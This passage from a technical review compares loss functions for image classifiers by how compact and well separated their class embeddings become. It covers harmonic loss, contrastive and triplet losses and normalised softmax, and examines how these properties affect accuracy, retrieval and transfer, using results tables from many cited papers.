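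Any positive λ gives this minimum, but a large λ gets the embeddings there sooner. The penalty's pull along an invisible direction is 2λ times the displacement and doesn't weaken as the prediction becomes confident. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli started λ at 0.01 and raised it by 5% every epoch until it reached one million, which takes about 380 of their 800 epochs. With ordinary class vectors, such a penalty would pull all the classes together near the origin. The class vectors have to grow very long to keep the logits apart.

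The embeddings therefore become tiny, so their absolute spread is not informative. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli also report a separation ratio that does not depend on scale. For each example, the ratio is the distance to the nearest other class mean divided by the distance to the example's own class mean. The table gives averages over examples and five training runs, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

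| Training | Ratio, CIFAR-10 | Ratio, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.9 | 1.2 | 94.50% | 77.22% |
| Cross-entropy, extra linear layer | 3.1 | 1.5 | 94.54% | 76.79% |
| Length penalty, no extra layer | 28 | 6.3 | 94.69% | 76.88% |
| Length penalty, extra linear layer | 299 | 195 | 94.98% | 77.96% |
| CosFace | 3.7 | 3.7 | 94.56% | 76.89% |
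| ArcFace | 5.5 | 4.9 | 94.64% | 77.29% |

If every example had a ratio above 5, the triangle inequality would guarantee that any two examples in a class are closer together than any example in that class is to one outside it. An average above 5 is weaker evidence, because a few examples very close to their class mean can raise it a lot. Even so, an average near 200 or 300 is far higher than the averages reached with angular margins.

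The penalty and the linear layer together raise the ratio much more than the penalty alone, while the layer alone barely changes it. One likely reason is that a linear layer can place classes symmetrically around the origin, whereas the activation function before it produces few negative values. In the penalised layer, each coordinate took roughly one of two opposite values, so the classes sat at corners of a hypercube. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli offer only a tentative explanation for this pattern. The hypercube arrangement needs fewer dimensions than a regular simplex, and a layer of only 32 dimensions gave a ratio of 214 for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100.

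Accuracy rose by only 0.5 and 0.7 points over plain cross-entropy, although the ratio rose more than 150-fold. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli tried four learning rates and chose the one with the highest test accuracy, so all the accuracies in the table are somewhat inflated.

They also measured how much they had to alter an image to change the prediction. On CIFAR-10, the required change grew from 1.3% of the image's length as a vector with cross-entropy to 59% with the penalised layer. The test, DeepFool, follows the network's gradients to find a small change. It may miss a smaller one, especially when those gradients have nearly vanished, so the improvement needs confirmation from attacks that do not rely on gradients.

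Sbailò and Ghiringhelli present their result as stronger than neural collapse, which they say does not require each class to shrink to a point. Papyan and colleagues' definition does require this in the limit, so the practical difference is how close training gets to that limit.

### Harmonic loss

Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, drop the exponential altogether. The probability of class k is proportional to a negative power of its distance d_k from the embedding:

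p_k = d_k⁻ⁿ / Σ_j d_j⁻ⁿ

The loss is still minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. With n = 2 and distances of 1, 3 and 3, the three terms are 1, 1/9 and 1/9, so the first class gets a probability of 0.82. Moving the embedding so that the distances become 0.5, 3 and 3 raises it to 0.95. When the embedding is at the correct class's centre, the probability is exactly 1 and the loss reaches its minimum of zero.

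Multiplying all the distances by 10 leaves the loss unchanged because the common factor cancels, so training can't lower the loss by enlarging the whole arrangement. Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* that this holds only when embeddings and centres grow together. Lengthening the embeddings alone changes the ratios between Euclidean distances.

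The loss for class c can be written as

ln(1 + Σ_{j≠c} (d_c/d_j)ⁿ)

Near the centre, the loss is roughly d_cⁿ times a constant, so the exponent controls how the pull fades. With n = 1, the pull stays equally strong all the way to the centre. With n = 2, it shrinks in proportion to the distance, as in centre loss, and with n = 28, it shrinks like the 27th power of the distance. If a language model has 50,000 wrong tokens, all twice as far from the embedding as the correct one, the error probability at n = 28 is about 0.0002. Little pull therefore remains, even though the embedding has moved only part of the way to the correct centre.

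A small exponent has the opposite problem. With n = 1 and 100 classes, the correct centre must be 891 times closer than each of the others to get a probability of 90%, and with ten classes it must be 81 times closer.

Harmonic loss does not set the distance between class centres either. If every embedding lies exactly on its class centre, the loss is zero wherever the centres are, as long as no two coincide. Moving the centres further apart lowers the loss while the classes are still spread out, but this effect disappears as the classes become compact.

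### Experiments with harmonic loss

Baek and colleagues first trained only the last layer on small sets of fixed points. With two points of different classes, harmonic loss fell faster than cross-entropy, and its class vectors stopped growing. In a second example, four points of different classes surrounded a fifth at the origin. The layer trained with harmonic loss classified all five correctly, but the linear layer failed because it had no biases. Expanding the squared distance shows that a linear layer with suitable biases can pick the nearest centre, so it could also classify all five.

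On MNIST, a single layer applied directly to the pixels reached 92.49% accuracy with harmonic loss and 92.50% with cross-entropy. The class vectors learned with harmonic loss looked like average digits, with weights near zero at the edges of the image. Cross-entropy left irrelevant weights there, because nothing in that loss removes them.

Small networks trained on arithmetic and logic tasks, with n = 1, showed larger differences between the two losses. On addition modulo 31, the network with harmonic loss arranged the numbers in a clean circle and generalised soon after fitting its training examples. With cross-entropy, the same network often generalised only with strong weight decay and after a long delay. On a task about remainders after division by 5, both losses grouped the numbers correctly, but the groups were more elongated with cross-entropy. These patterns appear in the vectors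 the networks learned for their input symbols, so they are only indirect evidence about the clusters before the last layer.

The largest model tested was a GPT-2 with 128 million parameters. After 10,000 steps, its loss on held-out text was 3.146 with harmonic loss and 3.159 with cross-entropy. Baek and colleagues set the exponent n to about 28, the square root of the embedding dimension, because distances between random points become relatively more alike as the dimension grows. They also trained the harmonic model with a learning rate ten times higher and a shorter warm-up, so the difference of 0.013 could come from those settings rather than from the loss function.

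### Distances other than Euclidean

In March 2026, Miller-Golub and colleagues replaced the Euclidean distance with 17 alternatives, all with n = 1, and compared them across 16 combinations of image dataset and network. No alternative was significantly more accurate than the Euclidean version. Eleven were significantly less accurate before correction for the number of tests, but none of the differences remained significant at the 5% level after it. The worst alternative, a form of Mahalanobis distance, which rescales directions by their covariance, lost a median of 65 points of accuracy.

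How distance-based losses compare with ordinary cross-entropy depends heavily on the network. The table's last column gives the most accurate alternative in each case. Bray–Curtis distance divides the sum of coordinate differences by the sum of coordinate sizes.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Euclidean harmonic | Best other distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 84.3% | 91.9% | 92.6% (cosine) |
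| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 62.8% | 65.0% | 66.4% (Mahalanobis) |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected network | 54.0% | 48.7% | 52.2% (Bray–Curtis) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 69.8% | 70.6% | 73.6% (cosine) |
| CIFAR-100, small convolutional network | 38.0% | 24.1% | 32.3% (Bray–Curtis) |
| CIFAR-100, fully connected network | 26.2% | 11.9% | 22.6% (Bray–Curtis) |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 39.9% | 28.6% | below 37.3% |

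The eight-point gain for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 looks large mainly because the baseline is weak. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli's smaller ResNet-18 reached 94.5% with cross-entropy on the same dataset, higher than any harmonic loss result in the table. On CIFAR-100, harmonic loss does much worse than cross-entropy with every network except ResNet-50. The cause may be the extreme distance ratios that n = 1 requires with 100 classes, and training with a larger exponent would be an easy way to test this.

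The loss used to produce these numbers is also uncertain. The main text gives the power law, but the appendices describe a softmax over negative distances. The softmax version isn't scale-invariant, and its pull fades exponentially as the distances grow.

Miller-Golub and colleagues argue that the new distances make embeddings more structured, on the grounds that fewer principal directions account for most of the variance. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the number of directions needed for 90% of the variance fell from 50, apparently the highest count they recorded, to 8 with cosine distance. This count does not measure compactness, since a hundred perfectly compact classes in a regular simplex would need 90 directions. A low count can also mean that the classes are poorly spaced. With Chebyshev distance, which uses only the largest coordinate difference, a single direction held at least 90%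 of the variance on CIFAR-10. The ten classes therefore lay nearly along a line, yet accuracy was 90.5%. This is consistent with harmonic loss giving only a weak incentive to space classes evenly.

### Centres placed in advance

Engineers can avoid the spacing problem by choosing the class centres before training. A fixed simplex classifier does this with an ordinary dot-product layer. *Maximum Class Separation as Inductive Bias in One Matrix* multiplies the network's output by a fixed matrix whose columns are the vertices of a regular simplex.

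This removes two kinds of freedom described earlier. An embedding with K − 1 dimensions has no invisible directions, because the simplex vectors span the whole space. The distances between embeddings match the distances between their centred logits, up to the constant factor √(K/(K − 1)). The network can no longer stretch the embeddings and compensate in the class vectors, as in the distorted three-class example.

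Fixing the class vectors leaves the rest of cross-entropy unchanged. Feature lengths are still unlimited and the pull on each sample towards its class still fades, so fixed vectors do not make classes compact by themselves. This is consistent with the earlier CIFAR experiments, in which fixing the class vectors at wide angles gave smaller sample margins than learning them.

Hyperspherical prototype networks (Mettes et al., 2019) also change the loss. The method first spreads the class centres over a sphere by reducing the largest cosine between any two. Training then minimises (1 − z)², where z is the cosine between an embedding and its own centre. The other classes do not appear in this loss, so the pull towards the centre does not depend on how well separated they are. The gradient with respect to z has magnitude 2(1 − z), which is 0.6 at z = 0.7. It shrinks linearly as z approaches 1,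 not exponentially as in softmax.

Fixing the class centres requires choosing which class gets which position. The choice makes no difference in a regular simplex, where all the centres are equally far apart, but Jiang and colleagues found that it matters when there are too many classes to form a simplex. A fixed simplex can also transfer poorly to new classes.

### Centres that repel each other

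Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap*, learn the positions but give spacing its own term. They define the hyperspherical uniformity gap as the difference between how evenly the class centres cover the sphere and how evenly the members of each class do. The first quantity should be high and the second low. The most practical version minimises

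α Σ_{c≠k} ‖w_c − w_k‖⁻² + β Σ_i ‖h_i − w_{y_i}‖

where all vectors have length 1, y_i is the class of example i, and α and β set the balance. The first term makes the centres repel each other like electric charges. The second pulls each embedding toward its own centre.

Because the second distance is not squared, its pull does not fade as an embedding nears its centre. For an angle θ between the embedding and its centre, the distance is 2 sin(θ/2) and its slope is cos(θ/2), which is 0.71 at 90 degrees, 0.97 at 30 degrees, and approaches 1 at the centre. The pull also does not depend on how far apart the other classes are.

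Between-class variance minus within-class variance, a simpler measure, can reach its maximum even when classes merge. Five of ten classes could share the north pole and the other five the south pole, which gives the largest possible between-class variance and no within-class variance. The new loss avoids this because the repulsion between two centres grows without limit as they meet.

Liu and colleagues prove that when K is at most d + 1, the loss is lowest when classes are compact and their centres form a regular simplex. When K = 2d, the centres lie at both ends of d perpendicular axes. As K grows without limit, they spread uniformly over the sphere. Normalised softmax has similar optima, so the advantage must again come from training.

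The two terms share the class centres, so they are completely independent only if the centres stay fixed during training. Even random fixed centres gave lower test error than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is plausible because random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With fixed centres, the loss requires only one distance per example instead of a score for every class, which could save a lot of memory in face recognition.

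The learned version also beat cross-entropy with three kinds of image network. On data with common and rare classes, the accuracies were as follows.

| Largest class ÷ smallest class | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, uniformity gap | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, uniformity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.29% | 90.41% | 66.74% | 67.83% |
| 10 | 87.85% | 88.20% | 62.31% | 63.33% |
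| 50 | 79.17% | 79.88% | 48.79% | 50.48% |
| 100 | 74.11% | 75.14% | 43.82% | 45.63% |

The gain grows with class imbalance, from 0.1 to 1.0 points on CIFAR-10 and from 1.1 to 1.8 on CIFAR-100. The repulsion term should have this effect, since it gives every pair of centres the same weight however rare the classes are. But these tests compare the new loss with cross-entropy, not with normalised softmax, so some of the gain may come from fixing the vectors' lengths, which had mixed effects on long-tailed data in Koromilas and colleagues' experiments.

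## Do losses that compare examples with each other do better?

Retrieval and face verification compare pairs of embeddings, so training on pairs seems natural too. These losses can keep pulling members of a class together after the network classifies them correctly, and they make classes much more compact than ordinary cross-entropy does. However, normalised softmax makes classes about as compact, and accuracy differs little in fair comparisons.

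### Pairs and triplets

Contrastive loss, from 2006, takes one pair of embeddings with the same label, at distance d₊, and one pair with different labels, at distance d₋:

max(0, d₊ − m₊) + max(0, m₋ − d₋)

The first term pulls the same-class pair to within m₊, and the second pushes the different-class pair at least m₋ apart. Many implementations set m₊ to 0, so the loss pulls members of a class together until they coincide. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) notes that the same thresholds apply to every pair, even though some classes vary more than others.

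Triplet loss compares distances instead. It takes an anchor a, a positive p from the same class and a negative n from another class:

max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

In the example with four points, suppose the anchor is (4, 5), the positive is (4, −5) and the negative is (−4, 5). The anchor is 10 from the positive and 8 from the negative, so with a margin of 1 the triplet loss is 3, although cross-entropy is almost zero. If the second coordinates are ±3 instead, the distances are 6 and 8 and the triplet loss is zero. Triplet loss therefore corrects the spread that would cause errors in a nearest-neighbour search, but it can reach zero without classes shrinking to points.

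Choosing the triplets is difficult. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 form about 11 trillion of them, and most soon have zero loss. Training on all the triplets in a batch can stall because so many are easy, while training only on the hardest gives noisy gradients. Many methods compromise, for example by choosing negatives that are close to the anchor but farther away than the positive.

### Supervised contrastive learning

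Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, avoid this search by comparing each example with the whole batch. They make two randomly altered copies of every image. The network turns each copy into a 2,048-dimensional embedding of length 1, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns that into a vector u of 128 numbers, again scaled to length 1. The loss for copy i is

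L_i = −(1/|P_i|) Σ_{p in P_i} ln(e^(γ u_i · u_p) / Σ_{a≠i} e^(γ u_i · u_a))

Here P_i is the set of all other copies with the same label, and a runs over every other copy in the batch. The scale factor γ is 10. After training, Khosla and colleagues discard the projection head, freeze the rest of the network, and train a linear classifier on the embeddings with cross-entropy. The contrastive loss therefore acts directly on the projected vectors and only indirectly on the embeddings that the classifier receives.

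Suppose an anchor has two positives, at cosines 0.9 and 0.7, and one negative at 0.2. Their shares of the sum are 88%, 12% and 0.08%, and the loss is 1.13. The loss cannot fall below ln 2, or 0.69, because the two positives' shares cannot add up to more than 1. The gradient pulls the anchor toward each positive with strength γ(1/|P_i| − share). This is 3.8 for the farther positive and −3.8 for the closer one, so the anchor is pushed away from the closer one. The gradient therefore evens out the cosines within a class even when the negative's share is tiny.

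The supervised contrastive loss can penalise spread within a class much more than normalised softmax does. In the earlier example with ten classes at γ = 10, each class split into two halves that tilted 30 degrees either way from its class vector, which raised the normalised softmax loss by only 0.0005. In a large batch, the same split raises the supervised contrastive loss by about 1.8. If the embeddings instead tilt in random directions in 128 dimensions, the cosines between embeddings of the same class are nearly equal, and the loss rises by only about 0.03.

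The position of the logarithm also matters. An alternative version of the loss averages the positives' shares before taking the logarithm, so it depends only on their total share. With this version, the split into halves raises the loss by only about 0.002. On ImageNet, it reached 67.4% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for the version above. Khosla and colleagues attribute the gap to how the two gradients weight the positives.

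The 78.7% compares with 77.6% for the paper's own cross-entropy training of the same ResNet-50 and 78.2% for the published baseline. Neither doubling the batch size nor training for 1,400 epochs improved the cross-entropy result, but better data augmentation did. Cross-entropy with CutMix, which pastes parts of images into one another, reached 78.6%.

### Does cross-entropy already contain a pairwise loss?

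Boudiaf, Rony and colleagues (2020), in *A unifying mutual information view of metric learning*, argue that cross-entropy does much the same work as these losses. For n examples, and without biases, the average cross-entropy splits into two parts:

−(1/n) Σ_i w_{y_i} · h_i + (1/n) Σ_i ln Σ_k e^(w_k · h_i)

They add (λ/2) Σ_k |w_k|² to the first part and subtract it from the second, which leaves the total unchanged. With the penalty added, the first part is lowest when each class vector is proportional to its class mean. Substituting those vectors gives what Boudiaf and colleagues call the tightness term:

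−(1/(2λn²)) Σ_i Σ_{j: y_j = y_i} h_i · h_j

The second part gives a contrast term. Let m_k be the sum of all embeddings, each weighted by its predicted probability for class k, divided by n. The term is

(1/n) Σ_i ln Σ_k e^(m_k · h_i/λ) − (1/(2λ)) Σ_k |m_k|²

Its first part pushes embeddings apart, and its second moves these weighted means away from the origin. If both substitutions gave the lowest possible values, cross-entropy would be an upper bound on the sum of the two terms, so lowering cross-entropy would tend to lower a pairwise loss.

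The argument requires a λ that makes both parts convex in the class vectors, but no positive λ makes the second part convex. Its logarithm grows at most linearly with the length of the class vectors, while the subtracted penalty grows with the square of that length. The second part therefore has no minimum, and the substitution does not guarantee a bound. The proposition's own term, "approximate bound-optimization", is safer.

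The tightness term also measures compactness only if the embeddings have fixed length. The dot products within a class add up to the squared length of the sum of its embeddings, which in the four-point example is 64 for each class whether the second coordinates are ±1 or ±5. When all embeddings have length 1, a longer class mean implies a tighter class, and the term matches the pull in centre loss. Boudiaf and colleagues did not fix the lengths in their training because doing so made the results worse.

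Their second argument uses mutual information, which measures how much information the embedding carries about the label. Maximising it favours embeddings that vary widely overall but little within each class. But mutual information reaches its maximum as soon as the embedding determines the label, as it does in every version of the four points.

The experiments are better evidence that cross-entropy can compete with losses that compare examples. Boudiaf and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with cross-entropy, dropout and label smoothing, and tested it on bird species absent from training. For 69.2% of images, the nearest neighbour by cosine similarity was of the same species, compared with 65.9% for the best competing method. They took the competing results from other papers, many of which used different networks.

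### The same minimum, but different training

*Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Graf, Hofer and colleagues, 2021) proves that the supervised contrastive loss and cross-entropy with limited lengths have the same ideal arrangement, a regular simplex with each class collapsed to a single point. The proof assumes embeddings of fixed length that can otherwise be placed anywhere, classes of equal size, and at most d + 1 classes in d dimensions.

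No arrangement is best for every batch, so the analysis has to consider all possible batches together. For a batch with equal numbers from two classes, the loss is lowest when the classes point in opposite directions, while for a batch with equal numbers from three classes, it is lowest when they are 120 degrees apart. Only the loss summed over all batches has the simplex as its minimum. In a simulation with twelve points in three classes, gradient descent reached a loss of 12.12016, against a theoretical minimum of 12.12015.

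Graf and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18 with each loss for 100,000 steps, without a projection head. The contrastive network had tighter classes, and its class means were closer to a regular simplex. The cross-entropy loss ended at 0.000248 on CIFAR-10, about three times its theoretical minimum, and training for five times as many steps lowered it only to 0.000227. The contrastive network also had lower test error. With augmentation, test error across the methods they compared ranged from 5.7% to 6.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.9% to 27.0% on CIFAR-100.

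The two losses differ more when some labels are wrong. When Graf and colleagues replaced a growing share of the labels at random, the number of steps that cross-entropy needed to fit every training example rose roughly in proportion to that share. The number rose much faster with the contrastive loss, and on CIFAR-10 the network trained with that loss could not fit all the examples once more than 80% of the labels were corrupted.

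They attribute this to the number of pairs. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, which form about 12.5 million pairs to pull together, while a CIFAR-100 class has 500 images and about 125,000 pairs. A mislabelled image adds one constraint to cross-entropy but thousands to the contrastive loss. This makes wrong labels harder to memorise, though it does not show that the network learns the correct ones instead.

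Class imbalance distorts the arrangement of classes under contrastive loss, as it does under cross-entropy. In *Engineering the Neural Collapse Geometry of Supervised-Contrastive Loss*, Gill, Vakilian and Thrampoulidis (2023) trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which five classes had 10 or 100 times fewer images than the others. The angles between the rare classes shrank as the imbalance grew. Adding fixed vectors at the corners of a regular simplex to every batch corrected this almost completely once they made up about a fifth of the batch.

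Gill and colleagues also show that when the fixed vectors far outnumber the examples, the loss for an example of class c becomes normalised softmax with fixed class vectors, plus an extra term −w_c · h. This term gives the same kind of constant pull as Cai and colleagues' centre term.

### Clusters after contrastive training

The experiments of Koromilas and colleagues also allow a comparison with normalised losses. Distances in the table are between training embeddings of the same class. The effective rank of the class means can be at most 99.

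| Training | Distance, CIFAR-10 | Distance, CIFAR-100 | Effective rank of means, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.69 | 1.05 | 57.1 | 72.1% | 75.4% |
| Supervised contrastive | 0.10 | 0.34 | 66.7 | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| NormFace | 0.14 | 0.06 | 96.2 | 72.4% | 76.4% |
| NONL | 0.16 | 0.06 | 99.0 | 73.6% | 76.5% |

Contrastive training made classes far more compact than ordinary cross-entropy did. If we interpret these distances as before, the typical angle between two members of a CIFAR-100 class was about 34 degrees. NormFace made the classes even tighter and spaced their means much more evenly. Contrastive training still had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-100, so tighter or more evenly spaced classes do not explain its advantage there. On ImageNet it was slightly less accurate than cross-entropy, whereas Khosla and colleagues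 found the reverse with their own settings.

A linear classifier usually follows contrastive training. The network is frozen by then, so adding the classifier changes only the class vectors, and the measures of the embeddings are identical with and without it. Koromilas and colleagues argue that the classifier destroys the arrangement the network has learned, because its class vectors no longer line up with the class means, but that mismatch comes from the class vectors alone.

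Koromilas and colleagues show that training a classifier is often unnecessary. Using the class means of the projected vectors as class vectors gave the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, and raised it from 84.8% to 86.8% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Computing the means takes one pass through the training data instead of many epochs. One reason to use them is a theorem that the contrastive loss has the same minima as a softmax loss built on class means. The researchers conclude that class means are the right classifier throughout training, but the theorem covers only the minima, so the accuracy results are better evidence for using them.

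### The fair-comparison critique

For years, papers on pairwise losses reported steady and sometimes very large gains, but the results listed in *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms* (2019) came from different networks and from embeddings of 64 to 1,024 dimensions. Musgrave and colleagues show how much the network alone matters. Before any training on birds, an image's nearest neighbour was the right species 41.1% of the time with one common network pretrained on ImageNet and 51.1% of the time with another.

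They also found that most papers chose their settings by looking at test results, and that many repeated very low scores for the older losses. Those scores seemed to come from a weak implementation that used few of the available pairs and a triplet margin of 1, when about 0.1 works best.

Musgrave and colleagues retested 13 losses with the same network and tuned each loss on held-out training classes. The table gives MAP@R for 128-dimensional embeddings on classes absent from training, averaged over ten runs. For each query image, MAP@R is computed over as many nearest neighbours as there are matching images, and it is higher when the correct ones come first.

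| Loss | Type | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (2006) | pairs | 21.18 | 17.24 | 40.37 |
| Triplet (2006) | triplets | 18.75 | 15.82 | 37.70 |
| Multi-similarity (2019) | pairs | 20.15 | 19.32 | 41.15 |
| Normalised softmax (2017) | class vectors | 20.96 | 18.73 | 42.35 |
| CosFace (2018) | class vectors | 21.21 | 18.80 | 40.69 |
| ArcFace (2019) | class vectors | 21.49 | 17.11 | 41.11 |

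Comparing examples directly brings no general advantage in this test. The original contrastive loss nearly matches the best result on birds, but normalised softmax beats triplet loss on all three datasets. The small batches of 32 images might have handicapped losses that depend on pairs, but batches of 256 gave roughly the same results on birds for all but one loss. The test did not include supervised contrastive learning or ordinary cross-entropy.

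### Spread and separation in 2026

In January 2026, *Variance & Greediness* compared seven losses by the clusters they produce and by retrieval. It kept a pretrained image network frozen and trained only a small two-layer network on top. These are the results for 196 models of car. Spread and separation are average cosine distances, and the last column shows how often the nearest neighbour was correct.

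| Loss | Spread within classes | Separation between classes | Nearest neighbour correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive | 0.363 | 0.909 | 42.9% |
| Triplet | 0.386 | 0.958 | 31.7% |
| Contrastive | 0.401 | 0.722 | 31.6% |
| InfoNCE | 0.585 | 0.867 | 23.6% |
| ArcFace | 0.008 | 0.181 | 13.0% |
| Centre contrastive | 0.008 | 0.222 | 12.0% |
| N-pair | 0.305 | 1.098 | 10.9% |

The three losses with the least spread relative to separation had the worst retrieval. One of them, N-pair, had the widest average separation, but its classes were unevenly spaced, so some could still lie close together. No loss was best on every dataset. Supervised contrastive learning was also best on CIFAR-10, but contrastive loss was best on birds, InfoNCE on small ImageNet pictures and triplet loss on clothing.

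*Variance & Greediness* concludes that contrastive loss and InfoNCE pull classes together quickly, while triplet and supervised contrastive losses preserve more variety. Its figures support this only in part, since InfoNCE left the largest spread on both cars and birds. The ArcFace figures for birds are identical to the contrastive loss figures for CIFAR-10, which looks like a copying error. InfoNCE and N-pair both use a softmax with one positive and many negatives, and Musgrave and colleagues treat them as the same loss. The gap between 23.6% and 10.9% therefore probably reflects differences in implementation. The comparison also has no cross-entropy baseline.

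### Comparing output distributions

Ye, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Conditional Mutual Information Surrogate Loss for Deep Neural Classifiers*, build compactness and separation into a single ratio. They scale each embedding to length 1, divide it by a temperature, pass each coordinate through a sigmoid, and divide by the total. The result is a list of d probabilities, one per coordinate and not one per class. The loss is

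average of D(p_i ‖ s_{y_i}) / Γ

where p_i is the distribution for example i and s_k is the average distribution of class k. The divergence D(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q) is zero only when p and q are equal. Γ averages the divergence between class averages and examples of other classes over all pairs of examples, counting same-class pairs as zero.

Suppose class A has the distributions (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), and class B has (0.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.6). The average divergence within classes is 0.024 and Γ is 0.19, so the loss is 0.13. Even if every example is easy to classify, the loss stays above zero until all the members of each class have the same distribution. To avoid recomputing class averages over the whole dataset, Ye and colleagues learn one distribution per class alongside the network. They then assign a new image to the class with the closest distribution instead of using a linear classifier.

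| Training on ImageNet | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.24% | 78.42% |
| Cross-entropy, softened labels | 78.37% | 79.10% |
| Focal loss | 78.11% | 79.75% |
| Supervised contrastive, same settings | 63.78% | 67.43% |
| Supervised contrastive, large batches | 78.70% | 79.33% |
| Mutual-information loss | 79.01% | 79.97% |

With ResNet-50, the gain over plain cross-entropy was 2.8 points, but softening the labels alone gained 2.1 points. With ResNet-101, the new loss beat focal loss, a version of cross-entropy that gives less weight to easy examples, by only 0.2 points. On CIFAR-100, averaged over three runs, it beat cross-entropy by 0.4 to 1.0 points without a linear classifier. Ye and colleagues also combined it with four methods for classifying microscope slides of tissue. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose by 0.016 to 0.045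 in every test.

The two contrastive rows differ by 15 points for ResNet-50. The runs under common settings used batches of 1,024 images, so about a third of the images had no other image of their class in the batch, and their only positive was their own second copy. Batch size is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Khosla and colleagues found that batches of 2,048 are large enough for most purposes, and they reached 79.1% with batches of 256 and a memory of 8,192 stored vectors. They also used a different optimiser on ImageNet, and using the same training settings for every loss can put some losses at a disadvantage.

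## Do tighter and better separated classes make a better model?

Tighter, better separated classes help with some uses of a network and harm others. Networks with such classes tend to be slightly more accurate on the classes they were trained on and, in some tests, better at rejecting unfamiliar inputs. The evidence conflicts on transfer, which means reusing a trained network's embeddings to recognise other classes. A comparison of nine losses found that tighter classes transfer worse, but a 2026 study found the best transfer with a loss designed to tighten classes.

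### Nine objectives and eight new tasks

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020), Kornblith, Chen and colleagues tuned each of nine training objectives on held-out images, then trained eight ResNet-50s on ImageNet with each one. The objectives included softmax and sigmoid cross-entropy, squared error, cosine softmax (normalised softmax with a bias for each class), and several additions to softmax, such as softened labels and a penalty on large logits.

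They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings for eight other image collections. They measured the clusters with the class separation index described earlier, which reaches 1 when all the embeddings of each class point in a single direction. The table gives accuracies in percent for six of the objectives.

| Objective | ImageNet | Class separation | Food | Cars | Pets |
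|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0 | 0.349 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Softened labels | 77.6 | 0.420 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Sigmoid | 77.9 | 0.427 | 73.4 | 56.1 | 92.5 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.601 | 68.1 | 48.3 | 92.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

All eight alternatives separated the classes more than softmax did, and all but squared error were significantly more accurate on ImageNet. But softmax had the highest average accuracy on the eight new tasks, at 76%, compared with 66% for cosine softmax and 48% for squared error. Objectives that separated the classes more tended to have lower average accuracy on the new tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The pattern also appeared with Inception v3, a different image network.

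Replacing the linear classifier with a vote among nearest neighbours gave a similar ranking. On cars, accuracy was 28.9% with softmax and 19.0% with cosine softmax. Image search also relies on nearest neighbours, so tight training classes do not guarantee good search results on new classes.

The nine objectives differ in many ways besides class separation. A cleaner test changed only the scale factor γ in cosine softmax:

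| γ | ImageNet | Class separation | Average over eight new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74.9 | 0.236 | 76.0 |
| 50 | 77.0 | 0.358 | 74.9 |
| 25 | 77.6 | 0.562 | 69.7 |
| 12.5 | 77.6 | 0.770 | 58.9 |

Lowering γ from 25 to 12.5 left ImageNet accuracy unchanged but reduced transfer accuracy by 11 points. At γ = 100, the network was the least accurate on ImageNet but transferred as well as one trained with ordinary softmax.

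The pets dataset is an exception, because several objectives that produce tighter classes slightly beat softmax on it. Of its 37 breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes, and Kornblith and colleagues could label 71.2% of the pets correctly just by translating an ImageNet classifier's predictions into breeds. In another test, they discarded the last layer and trained a new one on 40,000 images to recognise the original ImageNet classes. Softmax embeddings gave the lowest accuracy, and embeddings with greater class separation did substantially better. Tighter classes therefore seem to help a model recognise the classes it was trained on, but lose information about others.

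Fine-tuning the whole network on each new task made the choice of objective matter much less. Average accuracy then ranged only from 85.1% to 86.4% across objectives, with softmax at 86.2%. The choice of objective had mainly affected the last third of the network, which fine-tuning changes substantially anyway.

### A result in the other direction

Koromilas and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026, using frozen networks on eight tasks that were new to them. Six of these tasks were also in the earlier test. The last column averages all eight scores.

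| Training | Food | Cars | Pets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 68.0 | 25.9 | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| Fixed simplex | 57.2 | 9.8 | 49.2 | 54.6 |
| NormFace | 69.8 | 29.7 | 69.7 | 68.7 |
| NTCE | 69.3 | 28.1 | 69.4 | 68.3 |
| NONL | 70.7 | 38.1 | 72.9 | 70.7 |

NONL, whose pull never fades, was best on seven of the eight tasks, although the cars task accounts for about two-fifths of its gain over cross-entropy. On CIFAR, the three normalised losses produced much tighter and more evenly spaced classes than cross-entropy, so these results suggest that such classes transfer better.

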